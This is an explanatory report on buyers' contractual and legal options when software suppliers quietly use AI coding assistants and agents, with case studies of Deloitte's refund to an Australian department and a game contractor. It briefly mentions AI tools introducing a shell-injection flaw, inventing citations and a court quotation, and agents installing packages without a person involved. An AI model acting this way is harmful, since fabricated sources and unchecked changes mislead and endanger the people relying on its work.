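# What buyers can require from suppliers who use AI to write software without saying so

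## What does it mean for a supplier to use AI quietly, and why does it matter to the buyer?

Companies and public bodies buy a great deal of their software from other firms, whose developers now write much of it with AI. An AI coding assistant uses a language model to suggest, write or change code for a developer, and a coding agent does the same over many steps on its own. Undisclosed use means that a supplier uses such tools on a deliverable (whatever it hands over under the contract) without telling the buyer in terms the buyer could act on. A mention of "modern productivity tools" in the supplier's general policies would not count as disclosure, because the buyer could not learn from it which tools the supplier used, on which parts of the work, or what data went into them.

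Software written with AI may not use AI when it runs. A payroll system or a booking form can contain thousands of lines that an AI agent wrote and still do only arithmetic and storage. Buying an AI product, such as a chatbot, raises different concerns.

### Three ways of buying software

How much a buyer can see, and how much it can negotiate, depends on how it buys.

Bespoke software is written by a supplier for one buyer under a contract. The buyer approves the specification, meets the team, can ask for the source code (the program text that developers write) and can negotiate any term before it signs, but it does not see the developers' screens. Access * Ability's *Restricting Vendor Use of AI in Client Engagements* (2026), a newsletter article with sample contract wording, says the buyer has the most leverage before signing, when it can make every bidder list its AI tools, the tasks for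 each, and the data those tools will handle.

Off-the-shelf software is one product that a supplier licenses to many customers, often as a cloud service. The buyer sees the product and its documentation but seldom the source code, and usually accepts standard terms. A very large customer may negotiate changes to the terms, but no supplier will rewrite its product by hand for one licensee. The product also keeps changing after the sale. The law firm KJK points out in *The Hidden Legal Risks of AI Transformation* (2026) that AI features arrive in ordinary commercial software through routine updates, and another firm, Shumaker, warns in *When Your SaaS Vendor Becomes an AI Company Overnight* that companies hold cloud agreements nobody designed with AI in mind. Both firms are writing about AI features, which a customer can notice on the screen, whereas AI-written code is harder to notice because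 it can leave the screen unchanged.

In the third kind of purchase, the supplier passes part of the work to a subcontractor, perhaps a smaller firm abroad or a single freelancer. The buyer has no contract with the subcontractor and may not know who it is. The buyer's main tool is a flow-down, which requires the supplier to put the buyer's terms into its own contracts with subcontractors and tool vendors. Access * Ability would extend its AI restrictions to every subcontractor, freelancer and offshore worker, and let the buyer ask for copies of the relevant provisions. Without a similar requirement, a supplier can honestly but wrongly deny that AI was used in the work. The three kinds of purchase also overlap, since a bespoke system nearly always includes off-the-shelf components and often a subcontractor's module.

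### One small project, from specification to delivery

Suppose a housing association hires a six-person software firm to build a system where tenants report repairs and staff assign them to tradespeople. The firm charges by the day and expects the work to take twelve weeks.

The firm can use AI before anyone writes code. Its analyst meets the repairs staff, an AI note taker summarises the conversation, and a chat assistant turns the summary into draft requirements. The association reads and approves them as the firm's own work.

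The least visible way developers use AI is autocomplete. A developer types the name of a function, the editor proposes the next few lines, and one keystroke accepts them. In the file, the accepted lines look exactly like typed ones. Using a chat assistant is more deliberate. A developer who cannot find a bug pastes the code, the error message and perhaps a few real tenant records into the assistant, then copies the answer back. The pasted information leaves the firm.

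An agent takes on larger pieces of work. Asked to add a screen where tenants can cancel a repair, it reads the existing files, edits several of them, runs the program, corrects its own errors and opens a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes for a colleague to approve. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) describes such tools as able to work across an entire codebase with very little human intervention. KJK notes that agents also install software packages written by other people without a person involved.

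The firm also needs tests, small programs that check whether the code does what it should, and an assistant will write those too. If the agent misread the specification when it wrote the cancellation screen, its tests may repeat the mistake and pass even though the screen is wrong. A second AI tool may then review the pull request and leave comments before a human colleague clicks "approve". How closely that colleague reads the change, if at all, depends on the firm's habits and how much of the twelve weeks is left.

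When the project ends, the association receives a running system, a user guide, a test report full of passes, an invoice for days worked and, if it negotiated for them, the source code and its change history. All of this can look the same as what a firm without AI would have delivered. Even the change history may not reveal the use of AI, because, as Liu and colleagues note, developers mix AI code with their own and the record does not always show which is which.

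### How much code AI now writes

The firm in the example would be typical. JetBrains, which sells code editors and AI tools to go with them, asked more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026 how they had produced their code at work in the previous month. *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) reports that, on average, about 47% was fully written by agents, 38% was written with some AI assistance and 27% was written by hand. The figures add up to more than 100% because JetBrains averaged the midpoints of answer bands. One developer in five wrote no code without AI. These are developers' own estimates, and they vary by programming language and region. People who work mainly in C and C++ wrote 38% by hand, and heavy reliance on agents was about half as common in Europe as in East Asia.

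The chief executive of Cognizant, a large contractor that builds and runs software for other companies, told investors during its *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) that AI had assisted nearly 40% of its code. *Cognizant Q3 Earnings* (Gandharv, 2026) reports that AI assisted over 50% of its software development by the end of the third quarter. "Assisted" could cover anything from one accepted suggestion to a whole module, and a company that sells itself as an "AI builder" has no reason to count strictly. Nobody has measured the share for the whole industry, but AI use has clearly grown enough to make a promise of "no AI at all" unusual. To keep that promise, a supplier would have to switch off features in its developers' ordinary tools and make its staff work differently from most of their profession. Access * Ability, which is sympathetic to buyers who want such a promise, tells them to expect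 higher quotes and adds that refusing to pay more puts pressure on the supplier to cheat.

### Why nobody mentions it

Suppliers often don't mention AI because nobody asked. The contract template is older than the tools, the buyer's questionnaire covers passwords and insurance, and the developer has no more reason to mention an AI assistant than a spell-checker. Clemens, a writer on freelancing, reports in *Should You Tell Clients You Use AI?* (2026) that 25.9% of clients expect freelancers to tell them unprompted, while 8.6% of freelancers do. Employees behave similarly. BetaNews' *Almost half of Gen Z hide their AI use at work* covers a survey in which 45% of all employees kept their AI use quiet, and 57% of those aged 45 to 60 said this was because they saw no need to mention it.

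AI is easy to overlook because it is often built into ordinary development tools. By mid-2026, 90% of professional developers used coding agents at work at least weekly, according to JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), and several leading agents run inside JetBrains' own editors. A supplier can therefore truthfully report using "standard development tools" without mentioning AI. Under a sample clause from Access * Ability, a feature does not count as approved by the client just because it is on by default.

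Money is a less innocent reason for silence. If an agent finishes in an hour what used to take a day, a firm that bills by time earns less by being open about it. It can benefit from silence without falsifying a timesheet, by avoiding a conversation about its day rate. This motive weakens as contracts shift to outcome-based pricing. *AI reshapes India's IT services sector contracts* (Ishwarbharath, Abhirami and Suresh, 2026) reports that the head of Tata Consultancy Services said about 80% of contracts in one of its segments, which covers finance and human resources services, were outcome-based.

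Another reason to keep quiet is the fear that a client will think less of the work or refuse it. This fear seems to have some basis. Atlassian's *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring* describes an experiment in which participants rated a colleague's effort, competence and laziness to measure the penalty for using AI. Clemens cites a study of 4,093 people in which admitting AI use lowered trust and being exposed by someone else lowered it further, to 2.49 against 3.15. So silence protects a supplier only while the AI use stays hidden. But the participants in these studies were not buying software, and a procurement manager with a specification and an acceptance test may react quite differently from someone judging a colleague.

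Some people do conceal AI use on purpose. Fortune's *Workers are lying less about AI* (2026) reports a survey of 2,037 working American adults in which 32.5% admitted passing off AI work as their own, down from 48.7% a year earlier. But a buyer who discovers undisclosed use should not start by assuming that someone meant to deceive it.

### What the buyer has at stake

A supplier might object that the buyer is paying for working software, and that the supplier's methods are its own business. This objection is strong for some of the buyer's interests and very weak for others.

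The argument that it doesn't matter whether AI wrote the code is strongest on security and quality. A security hole in the repairs system does the same damage whoever wrote it, and customers say so themselves. In *AI Deliverables and Liability* (2026), the law firm Morgan Lewis writes that if a vendor's AI tool introduces a vulnerability, the customer will typically treat it like a human developer's error and expect the vendor to answer for it. Knowing that a supplier used AI still helps a buyer decide what to test. Liu and colleagues describe a change GitHub Copilot made to an open-source project, which ran a command through the operating system's shell in a way that could let an attacker insert their own commands if user input ever reached it. A later change removed the risk, but 22.7% of the AI-introduced issues the team tracked were still in the latest versions.

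The objection is about half right on price. A buyer who agreed to a fixed price and got what it ordered has little to complain about, at least until the next contract, but a buyer paying by the day has more. Gandharv reports that when a seven-person Cognizant team used the Devin coding agent to convert old software for Odyssey Logistics, the client recorded a net saving of 37% against the conventional approach. A client that doesn't know its supplier is using an agent can't bargain for a share of that saving. Clients who do know are bargaining hard. The head of Persistent Systems told Ishwarbharath and colleagues that clients wanted the same work for 25% to 30% less.

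The buyer also needs someone who understands the code. A system can pass its acceptance tests even if nobody at the supplier can explain it. When the association wants a change two years later, the firm then has to work out from scratch how its own product works. Liu and colleagues cite an extreme case, a compiler project at the AI company Anthropic, where the model Claude added nearly 500,000 lines within a few weeks. They doubt that all AI code produced at such a pace gets a thorough human review.

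Ownership and infringement are harder still to judge from the finished product. Copyright in AI output is unsettled in many countries, so Access * Ability warns that a client may not own the work it pays for. A client may also receive work that belongs to somebody else. For example, an AI assistant might reproduce part of an open-source project under a copyleft licence, which obliges anyone who distributes software based on that code to release it on the same terms. The association's system would still work, but the association would breach the licence if it passed the software on to a sister organisation on other terms. Licence conflicts are common. KJK reports that the software auditor Black Duck found them in 68% of 947 commercial codebases and attributes the latest rise partly to AI assistants that reproduce copyleft code.

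The objection fails altogether on confidentiality. When the developer in the example pasted tenant records into a chat assistant, the harm was done before the bug was fixed. Depending on the tool's terms, its operator may keep the records or train a model on them. Access * Ability notes that a single prompt can be a reportable breach where the law protects the data. Testing the delivered software would not reveal the disclosure.

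### The words in the contract

Buyers protect these interests with a few standard contract terms. A disclosure clause requires the supplier to tell the buyer whether and how it uses AI in the work. A consent clause forbids that use until the buyer approves it.

A warranty is a contractual promise that something is true or will be done, and breaking it gives the buyer a remedy such as repair, a refund or damages. The repairs firm might warrant that it used only the AI tools on an agreed list. Access * Ability proposes that the firm repeat the promise at every delivery, because a warranty given at signing doesn't cover habits the team picks up in week eight.

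An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's loss from a stated event. If the owner of the copyleft code sued the association, an indemnity for infringement would make the firm pay for the defence and any settlement.

Under either promise, the association can recover only up to the liability cap, which is the most a party can be made to pay under the contract. If the firm's cap equals its fee of £80,000 and the loss is £300,000, the association bears the other £220,000. Parties can set different caps for different risks, and Morgan Lewis suggests leaving ordinary defects under the general cap, with separate or higher caps for matters such as infringement and data protection.

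An audit right lets the buyer inspect the supplier's records, systems or staff. The sample wording in Access * Ability extends this right beyond the financial records that audits traditionally cover, to software inventories and logs of prompts and outputs. The article pairs the audit right with a duty to preserve those logs, because most commercial AI tools do not reliably produce them and an auditor who arrives a year after delivery may otherwise find no logs.

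## What can a buyer do if the contract does not mention AI?

A buyer who signed without any of these clauses can still rely on ordinary contract law and on some of the law on secrets, personal data and false statements. An English judge will imply a missing term only if the contract would make no commercial sense without it, or if both sides would have thought it too obvious to write down. A ban on AI coding tools meets neither test. American judges give more weight to trade custom, which favours the supplier now that these tools are so common. Using AI without saying so is therefore unlikely, on its own, to breach a contract that has no AI term. The buyer also needs a problem such as faulty code, a leak of secrets or personal data, or an untrue answer about AI use.

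No court or tribunal in England or the United States appears to have ruled on undisclosed AI use in a software delivery. Lawyers have to argue from older cases about poll-tax software, water pipes and railway wagons, so a judge could rule in a way neither side expects.

### Careless work and software that fails

In England, the Supply of Goods and Services Act 1982 requires a business that provides a service to use reasonable care and skill. Most US states impose a similar duty to do the work competently, though their courts have generally refused to hold programmers to the malpractice standard that applies to doctors and lawyers. Of the ordinary duties, this one comes closest to governing how a supplier writes its code. Using an agent does not breach it, but approving the agent's changes without reading them might, especially in a system that holds personal data. The buyer would have to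 show that a competent firm would have read them, and developers do not agree on how much agent-written code a person must read. A buyer who proves carelessness but lost nothing by it will recover only a token sum.

A claim about fitness for purpose depends entirely on the finished software. English statute requires goods to be of satisfactory quality and fit for purpose, but software delivered over the internet may not count as goods. In *St Albans v ICL* (1996), an error in a council's poll tax software made it overestimate how many people would pay. One appeal judge remarked that even when a program is not goods, the law would normally imply a term that it must be reasonably fit for its intended purpose. He did not need this point to decide the case, but buyers of bespoke software still usually start from it.

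In nearly every US state, a version of the Uniform Commercial Code gives buyers of goods similar warranties. Judges often apply it to off-the-shelf software, but some treat custom programming as a service, which leaves the buyer with only the supplier's duty to work competently. American suppliers can also disclaim these warranties in conspicuous wording, and usually do. English judges can refuse to enforce an unreasonable exclusion in a supplier's standard terms.

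### Accepting or refusing the delivery

A bespoke contract usually ties each payment to a milestone and an acceptance test. If the repairs system from the earlier example fails its test, the housing association can refuse the milestone, hold back that payment and ask the firm to fix the fault. If the system passes, and the association learns a month later that an agent wrote most of it, the association has no ground for sending it back, because the specification described only what the software should do. That might change if the contract named a senior developer who was to do the work personally, because the association could then argue that the developer had not done so.

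The two countries differ on how serious a defect must be before a buyer can reject goods or end a contract. The American code lets a buyer reject goods that fail to match the contract "in any respect", although the seller often gets a chance to fix the problem and is held to a looser standard for deliveries in instalments. An English business buyer cannot reject goods over a trivial breach, and can normally end a service contract only over a serious one. English buyers of goods also lose the right to reject after a reasonable time, though they can still claim damages. The American code gives buyers more protection against hidden defects, letting them take back their acceptance over a serious defect if it was hard to discover or if the seller's assurances led them to accept.

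Even if the association persuaded a judge that the firm had promised human-written code, it might win very little. A buyer of working software that an agent wrote is in much the same position as the homeowner in *Jacob & Youngs v. Kent* (1921), a New York case. The builder had installed a different brand of pipe from the one the contract specified, and the owner refused to make the last payment, although the pipe was just as good. The court sided with the builder. It charged him only the difference in the value of the house, which was next to nothing, and not the cost of opening up the walls. The House of Lords took a similar approach in *Ruxley v Forsyth* (1995), where a customer whose swimming pool was shallower than he had ordered got £2,500 for his disappointment instead of £21,560 to rebuild it.

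### Is an AI tool a subcontractor?

A supplier can usually pass work to others unless the customer chose that supplier for its personal skill. In *British Waggon v Lea* (1880), a different company took over the repair of hired railway wagons, and the court held that this did not release the customer from the contract. American law has essentially the same exception, which applies when the customer has a substantial interest in the original party doing the work.

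Many contracts also forbid subcontracting without approval. Whether such a clause covers AI tools depends on its wording. The *Panel Head Agreement* (2023) from Australia's Department of Finance, which sets the standard terms on which government agencies hire management consultants, defines a subcontractor as a party that the consultant engages to perform part of the services. A language model is not a party, and the company that runs it can argue that it sells access to a tool, as a spreadsheet maker does. That argument seems persuasive for autocomplete, but it is weaker for an agent that takes a written task and returns a finished module, which is roughly what a junior subcontractor does.

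Under the same agreement, consultants do not need approval for subcontracts that are part of their ordinary business, unless the subcontractor will have access to the agency's material or confidential information. If a court did treat an AI vendor as a subcontractor, the consultant would need approval to put the agency's material into the tool.

The buyer may also be dealing with more companies than it thinks. *Rethinking contracts in the AI era* (2026), a presentation by the Australian law firm HWL Ebsworth, calls this the "sub-processor problem". The supplier relies on another company to host the software, and that company may in turn rely on the one that built the model.

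### Confidential material in a prompt

If the software works, the buyer's best claim is for breach of confidentiality, because disclosing confidential information is a breach even when the software has no defects. Contracts usually contain a confidentiality clause, but English law protects a buyer without one if the information was confidential, the supplier received it in circumstances that implied a duty to keep it confidential, and the supplier then used or disclosed it without permission. American law is narrower. Trade-secret statutes protect information that has value because it is secret, provided the owner took reasonable steps to keep it secret. A buyer whose information falls outside that definition needs a confidentiality clause or another statute.

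Whether a prompt counts as disclosure depends on the tool. A model that runs on the supplier's own machines sends nothing out. A business subscription may bind the AI company to secrecy, and some clauses let a supplier share information with service providers on those terms. The Australian panel agreement is narrower. It lets a consultant share confidential information with its own personnel, advisers and insurers, and defines "personnel" as natural persons, so an AI company would be an outsider unless the agency had consented. Its definition of confidential information can also cover material the consultant creates for the agency. Under terms like these, a developer could breach the clause without pasting anything, because a coding assistant may send the open file to its vendor to suggest the next line.

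An English buyer has a further right if the supplier handles personal data on its behalf. UK data protection law forbids the supplier to bring in another processor without the buyer's written authorisation. The firm that pasted tenant records into a chat assistant would have broken that rule, whatever its contract with the association said about AI, unless an existing authorisation covered the assistant's operator. The United States has no general federal equivalent, though its health privacy law requires a contractor to have a written agreement with any subcontractor that receives patient records.

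A breach is easier to prove than the loss it caused. The buyer can ask a court to stop further use of the text and order its deletion, but this may not help much if the AI company has already trained a model on it. English judges can award the fee the buyer might reasonably have charged for releasing the information, and American trade-secret law allows a reasonable royalty. Threatening to end the contract may be more useful. The panel agreement lets the Department of Finance remove a consultant from the panel immediately for a breach of confidentiality, without a chance to put it right.

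### Silence and untrue answers

A supplier that says nothing about AI has usually not misrepresented anything. Under English law, a seller has no general duty to volunteer information, even if the buyer would obviously want it. American courts are slightly more willing to treat silence as a false statement. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a summary of contract law that judges often follow, does so in some cases, including where one side knows that the other is mistaken about a basic assumption of the deal and fair dealing requires it to speak. A buyer could argue that human authorship was such an assumption, but this argument is much weaker than it would have been in 2021 because agents now write so much professional code.

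A buyer may have a claim if the supplier gave a misleading answer to a question about how it would write the software. A supplier that says "Our six developers will write everything themselves" when it already plans to use AI agents has misstated a fact, because it has misdescribed its current plans. A half-truth can also count as a misrepresentation. An English buyer who signed because of a false statement can ask the court to undo the contract, and can claim damages unless the supplier proves that it had reasonable grounds to believe what it said. In the US, such a buyer can generally undo the contract if the statement was fraudulent or material. Suppliers try to block these claims with a clause in which the buyer agrees that it relied on nothing outside the written contract. In England that clause cannot protect a supplier that lied, but some US states will enforce a clearly worded one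 even against an allegation of fraud.

Before signing, a buyer can ask the supplier in writing whether it uses AI. If the answer is untrue, the buyer has a remedy it would not otherwise have, even if the contract stays the same. An untrue answer given after signing cannot have persuaded the buyer to sign, but it may have persuaded the buyer to accept a milestone or pay an invoice. If the supplier charges day rates and bills eight hours for two hours of work, the invoice is false whether or not the developer used AI.

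A buyer who has already signed may have useful general rights under the contract. Under the panel agreement, an agency can audit a consultant's working practices as they relate to the job, which would include its use of AI. The agency can also cancel without giving a reason on ten business days' notice, paying for the work done up to then plus certain unavoidable costs. For a buyer who does not want AI-written software, cancelling this way is more useful than any claim for breach.

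### Deloitte and the Australian employment department

The best-documented dispute over undisclosed AI use concerns a report about software. In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired Deloitte Australia to review the IT system that automates penalties for welfare recipients, under a contract worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. Deloitte examined the system's code and delivered a statement of assurance and a final report, but no software.

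DEWR had agreed to some use of AI. Deloitte described this in a letter of 2 September 2025, which the Department of Finance (2025) released under freedom of information law. Deloitte had proposed a tool and set out its risks. After an internal assessment, DEWR consented to the use of a ChatGPT-based tool, which DEWR itself licensed and hosted, to analyse the code. But shortly before delivery, Deloitte's team also used ChatGPT and MyAssist, the firm's in-house assistant, to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. Deloitte's staff reviewed the AI output but missed some of the errors.

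The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) also missed the invented sources when it checked Deloitte's report. In emails that the department released (DEWR, 2025), an official listed twelve "formatting issues" three days before the final version was due. Nine were broken links and three concerned page numbers, and the official did not ask whether the sources existed. After publication, Chris Rudge, a researcher at Sydney University, noticed a book with an absurd-sounding title attributed to an author he knew of, as Paoli (2025) reported in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*. The report also contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment.

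Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at DEWR, set out the complaint in a letter of 8 September 2025, which DEWR also released (Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, 2025). She wrote that Deloitte's staff had apologised at once for the errors but had never told DEWR that generative AI caused them. Deloitte had just told the Department of Finance that its staff had told DEWR this. HCAMag's *Deloitte's AI mess just got worse* reports that Deloitte corrected itself four days after Rishniw's letter.

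Rishniw asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the price, for two reasons. The payment depended on the report meeting professional quality standards, and the report had errors. Deloitte had also acknowledged that its staff did not follow its internal policy on telling clients about AI. The first reason is an ordinary complaint about a bad result. The second is unusual, because a firm's internal policy is not normally a promise to its customers, so they cannot normally sue over a breach of it. The admission was still awkward for Deloitte, since a firm that has broken its own rules will struggle to show that it took due care.

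Neither reason relied on a contract term about AI, and there may not have been one. Deloitte worked under the panel agreement, and the standard version from July 2023 does not mention AI in its clauses on performance, warranties, subcontracting, confidentiality, security or audit. An agency can add terms in its own order. Deloitte's order and a variation of June 2025 are not among the released letters, and either could record the consent to the code-analysis tool. But Rishniw cited no AI term when she asked for the money. She could have cited the agreement's general terms, which require due skill and care, oblige the consultant to correct its errors and forbid misleading or deceptive conduct.

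Deloitte refunded about a fifth of the price, and its chief executive wrote in a letter of apology (Deloitte, 2025) that the firm had not followed appropriate review and oversight processes. DEWR recovered the money without going to court or relying on an AI clause, and it kept the report's recommendations. It had advantages that most software buyers lack. The press was watching, Deloitte wanted more government work, and the defects were easy to prove because anyone with a library catalogue can check whether a cited book exists. Finding a flaw in delivered code requires the source code and someone able to read it.

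Deloitte faced consequences beyond the refund. Its corrected report of September 2025 recorded the AI use that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) had agreed to, but HCAMag found no mention of the tools used on the citations. DEWR published a further corrected version in February 2026, according to its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025). By December 2025 the Department of Finance was reviewing Deloitte's listing as an approved supplier, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025), and officials had told the big consultancies to expect disclosure requirements in future contracts. For a firm that sells to government, losing that listing would cost far more than the A$97,587 refund.

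### The contractor who could not fix his own code

Haley MacLean, a lawyer who specialises in video game contracts, described a dispute that did involve software in posts on the social network Bluesky. GamesRadar+'s *Just because you can order at a restaurant* reported it in October 2026. MacLean named neither her client nor the contractor. Only her side's account is available, and no judge has tested it.

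A contractor programming a game delivered a milestone that was broken and full of faults. When the client asked for revisions before accepting the work, he said he could not make them but still wanted full payment. It then emerged that AI had produced all of the code and that, in MacLean's words, "he doesn't even know what he made". He had also put the game's confidential details into the AI tool, which MacLean calls a breach of confidentiality. The client refused to pay.

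The client would have equally good grounds for refusing to pay if the contractor had written the bad code by hand, because he delivered something that did not work, the client had not accepted it, and he turned down the chance to repair it. But using AI made him less able to repair it. A programmer who has written a faulty module can usually find the fault, given time, but this contractor had only the tool that had produced the problem. Before accepting a milestone, a buyer can test for this by asking the developer to explain a piece of the code and make a small change to it.

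The confidentiality complaint would stand even if the milestone had worked perfectly. Its strength depends on facts that MacLean did not give, including which tool the contractor used, on what terms, and how the contract defined confidential information. If the contractor used a consumer chatbot and the contract had an ordinary secrecy clause, he would have very little defence.

Withholding payment is also a limited remedy. The client kept its money but lost time, which may matter more to a studio with a release date. The client could claim the extra cost of hiring a replacement, but suing a single contractor for that is often not worth the legal fees. MacLean did not say whether this contract had a clause on AI. She told GamesRadar+ that such clauses are now standard in her field, and that she would push to add one to any publishing contract that lacked it.

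## What do governments already ask their software suppliers to disclose?

Governments buy a lot of software and write their own contract terms, so they are better placed than most buyers to make suppliers disclose their use of AI. Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States have all tried to do this. Only Australia has a standard clause that clearly covers a developer's coding assistant, and Australian agencies can leave it out.

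In March 2026 the US General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that agencies across the federal government can buy from, drafted a clause that would have required contractors to disclose every AI system they used to perform a contract. The final version, which took effect on 19 October 2026, exempts tools that contractors use only internally, unless the official in charge of the contract decides otherwise.

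The rules are easiest to compare by applying them to one contract. Suppose a fisheries agency hires a firm to build a system that issues fishing licences. The firm's developers use a code editor assistant that sends the open file to an AI company and returns suggestions, and they give larger jobs to an AI agent. The finished system checks applications and prints licences, and contains no AI.

| | Australia | United Kingdom | United States |
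|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument | Four model clauses (2025) that agencies may add to a contract | Guidance to officials (2025) with sample tender questions | Standard clause for GSA contracts (final text 2026) |
| Trigger | The supplier uses AI to provide the goods or services | Officials expect AI in the delivery of a service and choose to ask | The government buys a system with a language model as a material feature, and the model handles government data |
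| Duty | Get written approval first, check the outputs, avoid banned systems | Answer the question | Protect the data, vet subcontractors, report material violations within 72 hours |
| Record | Tools used, how, with what data, and connected systems | The answer in the tender | Subcontractors' attestations and proof of vetting |
| Sanction | Ordinary remedies for breach of contract | None of its own | Suspension of the model, and a share of the removal costs after termination for cause |
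| The licence system | The firm needs approval | The firm could honestly answer yes or no | Outside the clause, unless the contracting officer brings it in |

### Australia wants approval first

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), which writes contract terms for the government's technology purchases, published its model AI clauses on 17 March 2025. The Australian Government Solicitor (AGS), the government's legal practice, helped draft them. AGS's summary, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) model clauses* (2025), describes one set for services in which the seller may use AI and a much longer set for buying a custom-built AI system. The fisheries agency needs the services set, which has four clauses.

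Clause 1.1 requires the seller to get the agency's written approval before it uses an AI system to provide the goods or services. Mallesons' *The DTA's Model AI Clauses* calls this requirement broad and gives a software provider that uses AI to help with coding as an example of a seller that needs consent. If the contract includes the clause, the licensing firm needs approval before its developers start using the assistant, whether it is an autocomplete tool or an agent.

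Mallesons suggests that an agency adopting the clause choose between approving a system for several uses and approving each use separately, and warns that constant reviews could delay a large project. The licensing firm might have an assistant, an agent, a code reviewer, a test writer and a meeting note taker. Approving five tools might take an afternoon, but approving each tool for each kind of task could mean twenty or more decisions, with developers waiting for each one. If the company behind the assistant replaces its model halfway through the project, the parties may also disagree about whether the firm is still using the system the agency approved.

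Under clause 1.2 the seller must run quality checks to ensure that the AI system's outputs are accurate and reliable. Mallesons doubts that any supplier can guarantee this, since quality checks rarely eliminate a model's errors. But a supplier can check the outputs well enough that the product it delivers is reliable, and that seems the right way to read the clause for code. An assistant's wrong suggestions do no harm if the developer rejects them, so the agency should care about the testing and review of the code that goes into the licensing system.

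Clause 1.4 forbids the seller to use banned AI systems and requires it to keep them out of its supply chain. The ban covers only the systems that the agency names in its statement of requirement. Mallesons advises a cross-reference to the Department of Home Affairs' directions, which already keep the Chinese company DeepSeek's products off government systems. The clause can be hard to obey for code because some coding tools let each developer pick a model, so the licensing firm would need to know which models its freelancers picked. Mallesons expects suppliers to have trouble complying because they may not check their supply chains in a way that an auditor could verify.

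According to AGS, clause 11 in the longer set of clauses forbids the seller to put the buyer's data into a language model unless the contract allows it. An agency buying ordinary software might not look in that set, but this clause would most directly stop a developer from pasting licence holders' records into a chat assistant. AGS tells buyers to choose clauses that suit how AI will be used in their contract, and the fisheries agency would do well to include this one.

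A firm that uses its AI assistant without approval breaches the contract, but the agency will recover little money if the licensing system works. The clause is more useful while the project is running, because the agency can insist that the firm stop, or ask what the firm has already sent to the AI company.

### Records that the agency may ask for too late

Clause 1.3 requires the seller to keep details of which AI systems it used, how it used them, what data they collected, processed and stored, and which other systems they interacted with. The details about data and other systems matter most for agents, which may have read the test database, installed other people's packages and run commands on the firm's servers. An assistant that only suggests lines of code touches little beyond the open file.

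The seller must give these records to the agency on request. But Mallesons notes that this duty applies only while the seller is using AI to deliver the services, and suggests that agencies consider extending it. This is a serious gap for software. Suppose the agency accepts the licensing system in June, and in November another company complains that one module copies its code. If the agency asks which tool wrote the module, the seller can reply that its duty to hand over the records ended when it finished the work in June.

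A firm could end the duty before delivery by doing the last fortnight's work by hand. It would be strange to do this on purpose, but a firm might well stop using its agent near the end of a project because only small fixes are left. The agency can avoid the problem by requiring the firm to hand over its records with each milestone. It then has them when the complaint arrives and doesn't need to argue about whether the duty still applied.

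Mallesons warns that suppliers may pass on the cost of keeping records. For the licensing firm, that cost depends on what "how the AI systems were used" means. If one line per tool is enough, the firm can write the whole record in ten minutes, but the agency will learn almost nothing from it. If the phrase covers every prompt and reply, the firm will probably have to set up its own logging.

### Two boxes on a form

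Australia's Department of Finance has also announced a new section on AI, with two options, in the forms that agencies use to request quotes, according to an email released under freedom of information law. The department runs panels of approved suppliers from which agencies hire management consultants and contract staff, including the consultancy panel under which Deloitte worked for the employment department.

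Under Option 1, the agency consents to the use of AI. Each supplier must then say which systems it proposes to use, how and to what extent, and what arrangements it has for data handling and governance. Under Option 2, the agency does not consent, and the form includes a reminder that the supplier cannot use AI systems to deliver the services. If the agency consents, the resulting work order limits the supplier to the approved systems and requires it to check their outputs and keep detailed records.

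This seems better than a set of optional clauses. An agency official who has never thought about AI will not look for clause 1.1, but will notice two options on a form. Suppliers also learn the agency's position before they name a price, so one that would need more developer days without its AI agent can quote for them.

Option 2 would be hard for software suppliers to meet, since most professional developers now use coding agents. Whether developers must also turn off autocomplete depends on how the form defines AI systems. An agency that picks Option 2 because it sounds safer may get fewer quotes, or get promises that suppliers have not told their developers about.

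The panels also don't cover the most obvious case, an agency that wants a complete licensing system. It would more naturally go to the government's Digital Marketplace, which AGS describes as the panel for digital and technology services. The DTA's clauses are available there, but the agency has to choose them. The result may be that a contract programmer on the agency's own team must answer a question about AI, while a firm that builds the whole system elsewhere is not asked.

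After Deloitte's refund, the public service minister, Katy Gallagher, announced an AI plan for the public service. The Oberon Review, a local newspaper, reports that the plan requires suppliers on the two panels to declare any planned use of AI when they respond to a request for quotes. The plan also provides for new model clauses. One would make consultants and contractors fully responsible for their services "regardless of whether generative AI is used in their development or delivery". Another would cover transparency and accountability in their use of generative AI.

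The responsibility clause would change little for software. A firm that delivers a broken licensing system already has to answer for it, and blaming an AI agent is not much of a defence. Requiring suppliers to declare planned AI use is more valuable, but a supplier can honestly plan to use no AI in March and start using it in May. The agency therefore also needs the work order's rule that the supplier may use only approved systems.

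### Britain asks but does not score the answer

The UK Government's *PPN 017* (2025) is a procurement policy note, which is guidance for officials on one aspect of buying. It applies to central government departments, their executive agencies and other national public bodies, and councils may also follow it. The February 2025 version updated an earlier note to match the Procurement Act 2023, and the government said the update did not change the policy.

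Most of the note, including two of its three example questions, is about suppliers who use AI to write their bids. But paragraph 11 warns that AI is becoming more common in the delivery of "non-AI" services. It says that where a supplier is likely to use AI, officials "may wish to require suppliers to declare this". They can then carry out further checks or change the contract.

For this purpose they can use Example Disclosure Question 3, which covers whether AI or machine learning technologies are "used as part of the products/services" that the supplier intends to provide. The licensing firm could answer no because its product contains no AI, or yes because its service consists of writing software, which its developers do with AI all day. A supplier that answers yes is then asked how AI is "integrated into your service offerings", wording that better fits a feature such as automatic translation.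 Paragraph 11 supports the broader reading because it is about how a supplier delivers a service. Still, a firm that answered no would have a reasonable defence, so a buyer who wants to know about coding assistants should name them in the question.

The note's example shows how officials might overlook a supplier's use of AI to write software. It describes a department buying a video conferencing system, where the supplier may offer transcription or live translation that uses generative AI. The department should consider what happens to the meeting records, and forbid the supplier to train models on them without written approval. This is sensible advice about an AI feature that users can see, but the note has no example of a supplier that uses AI to write the conferencing software.

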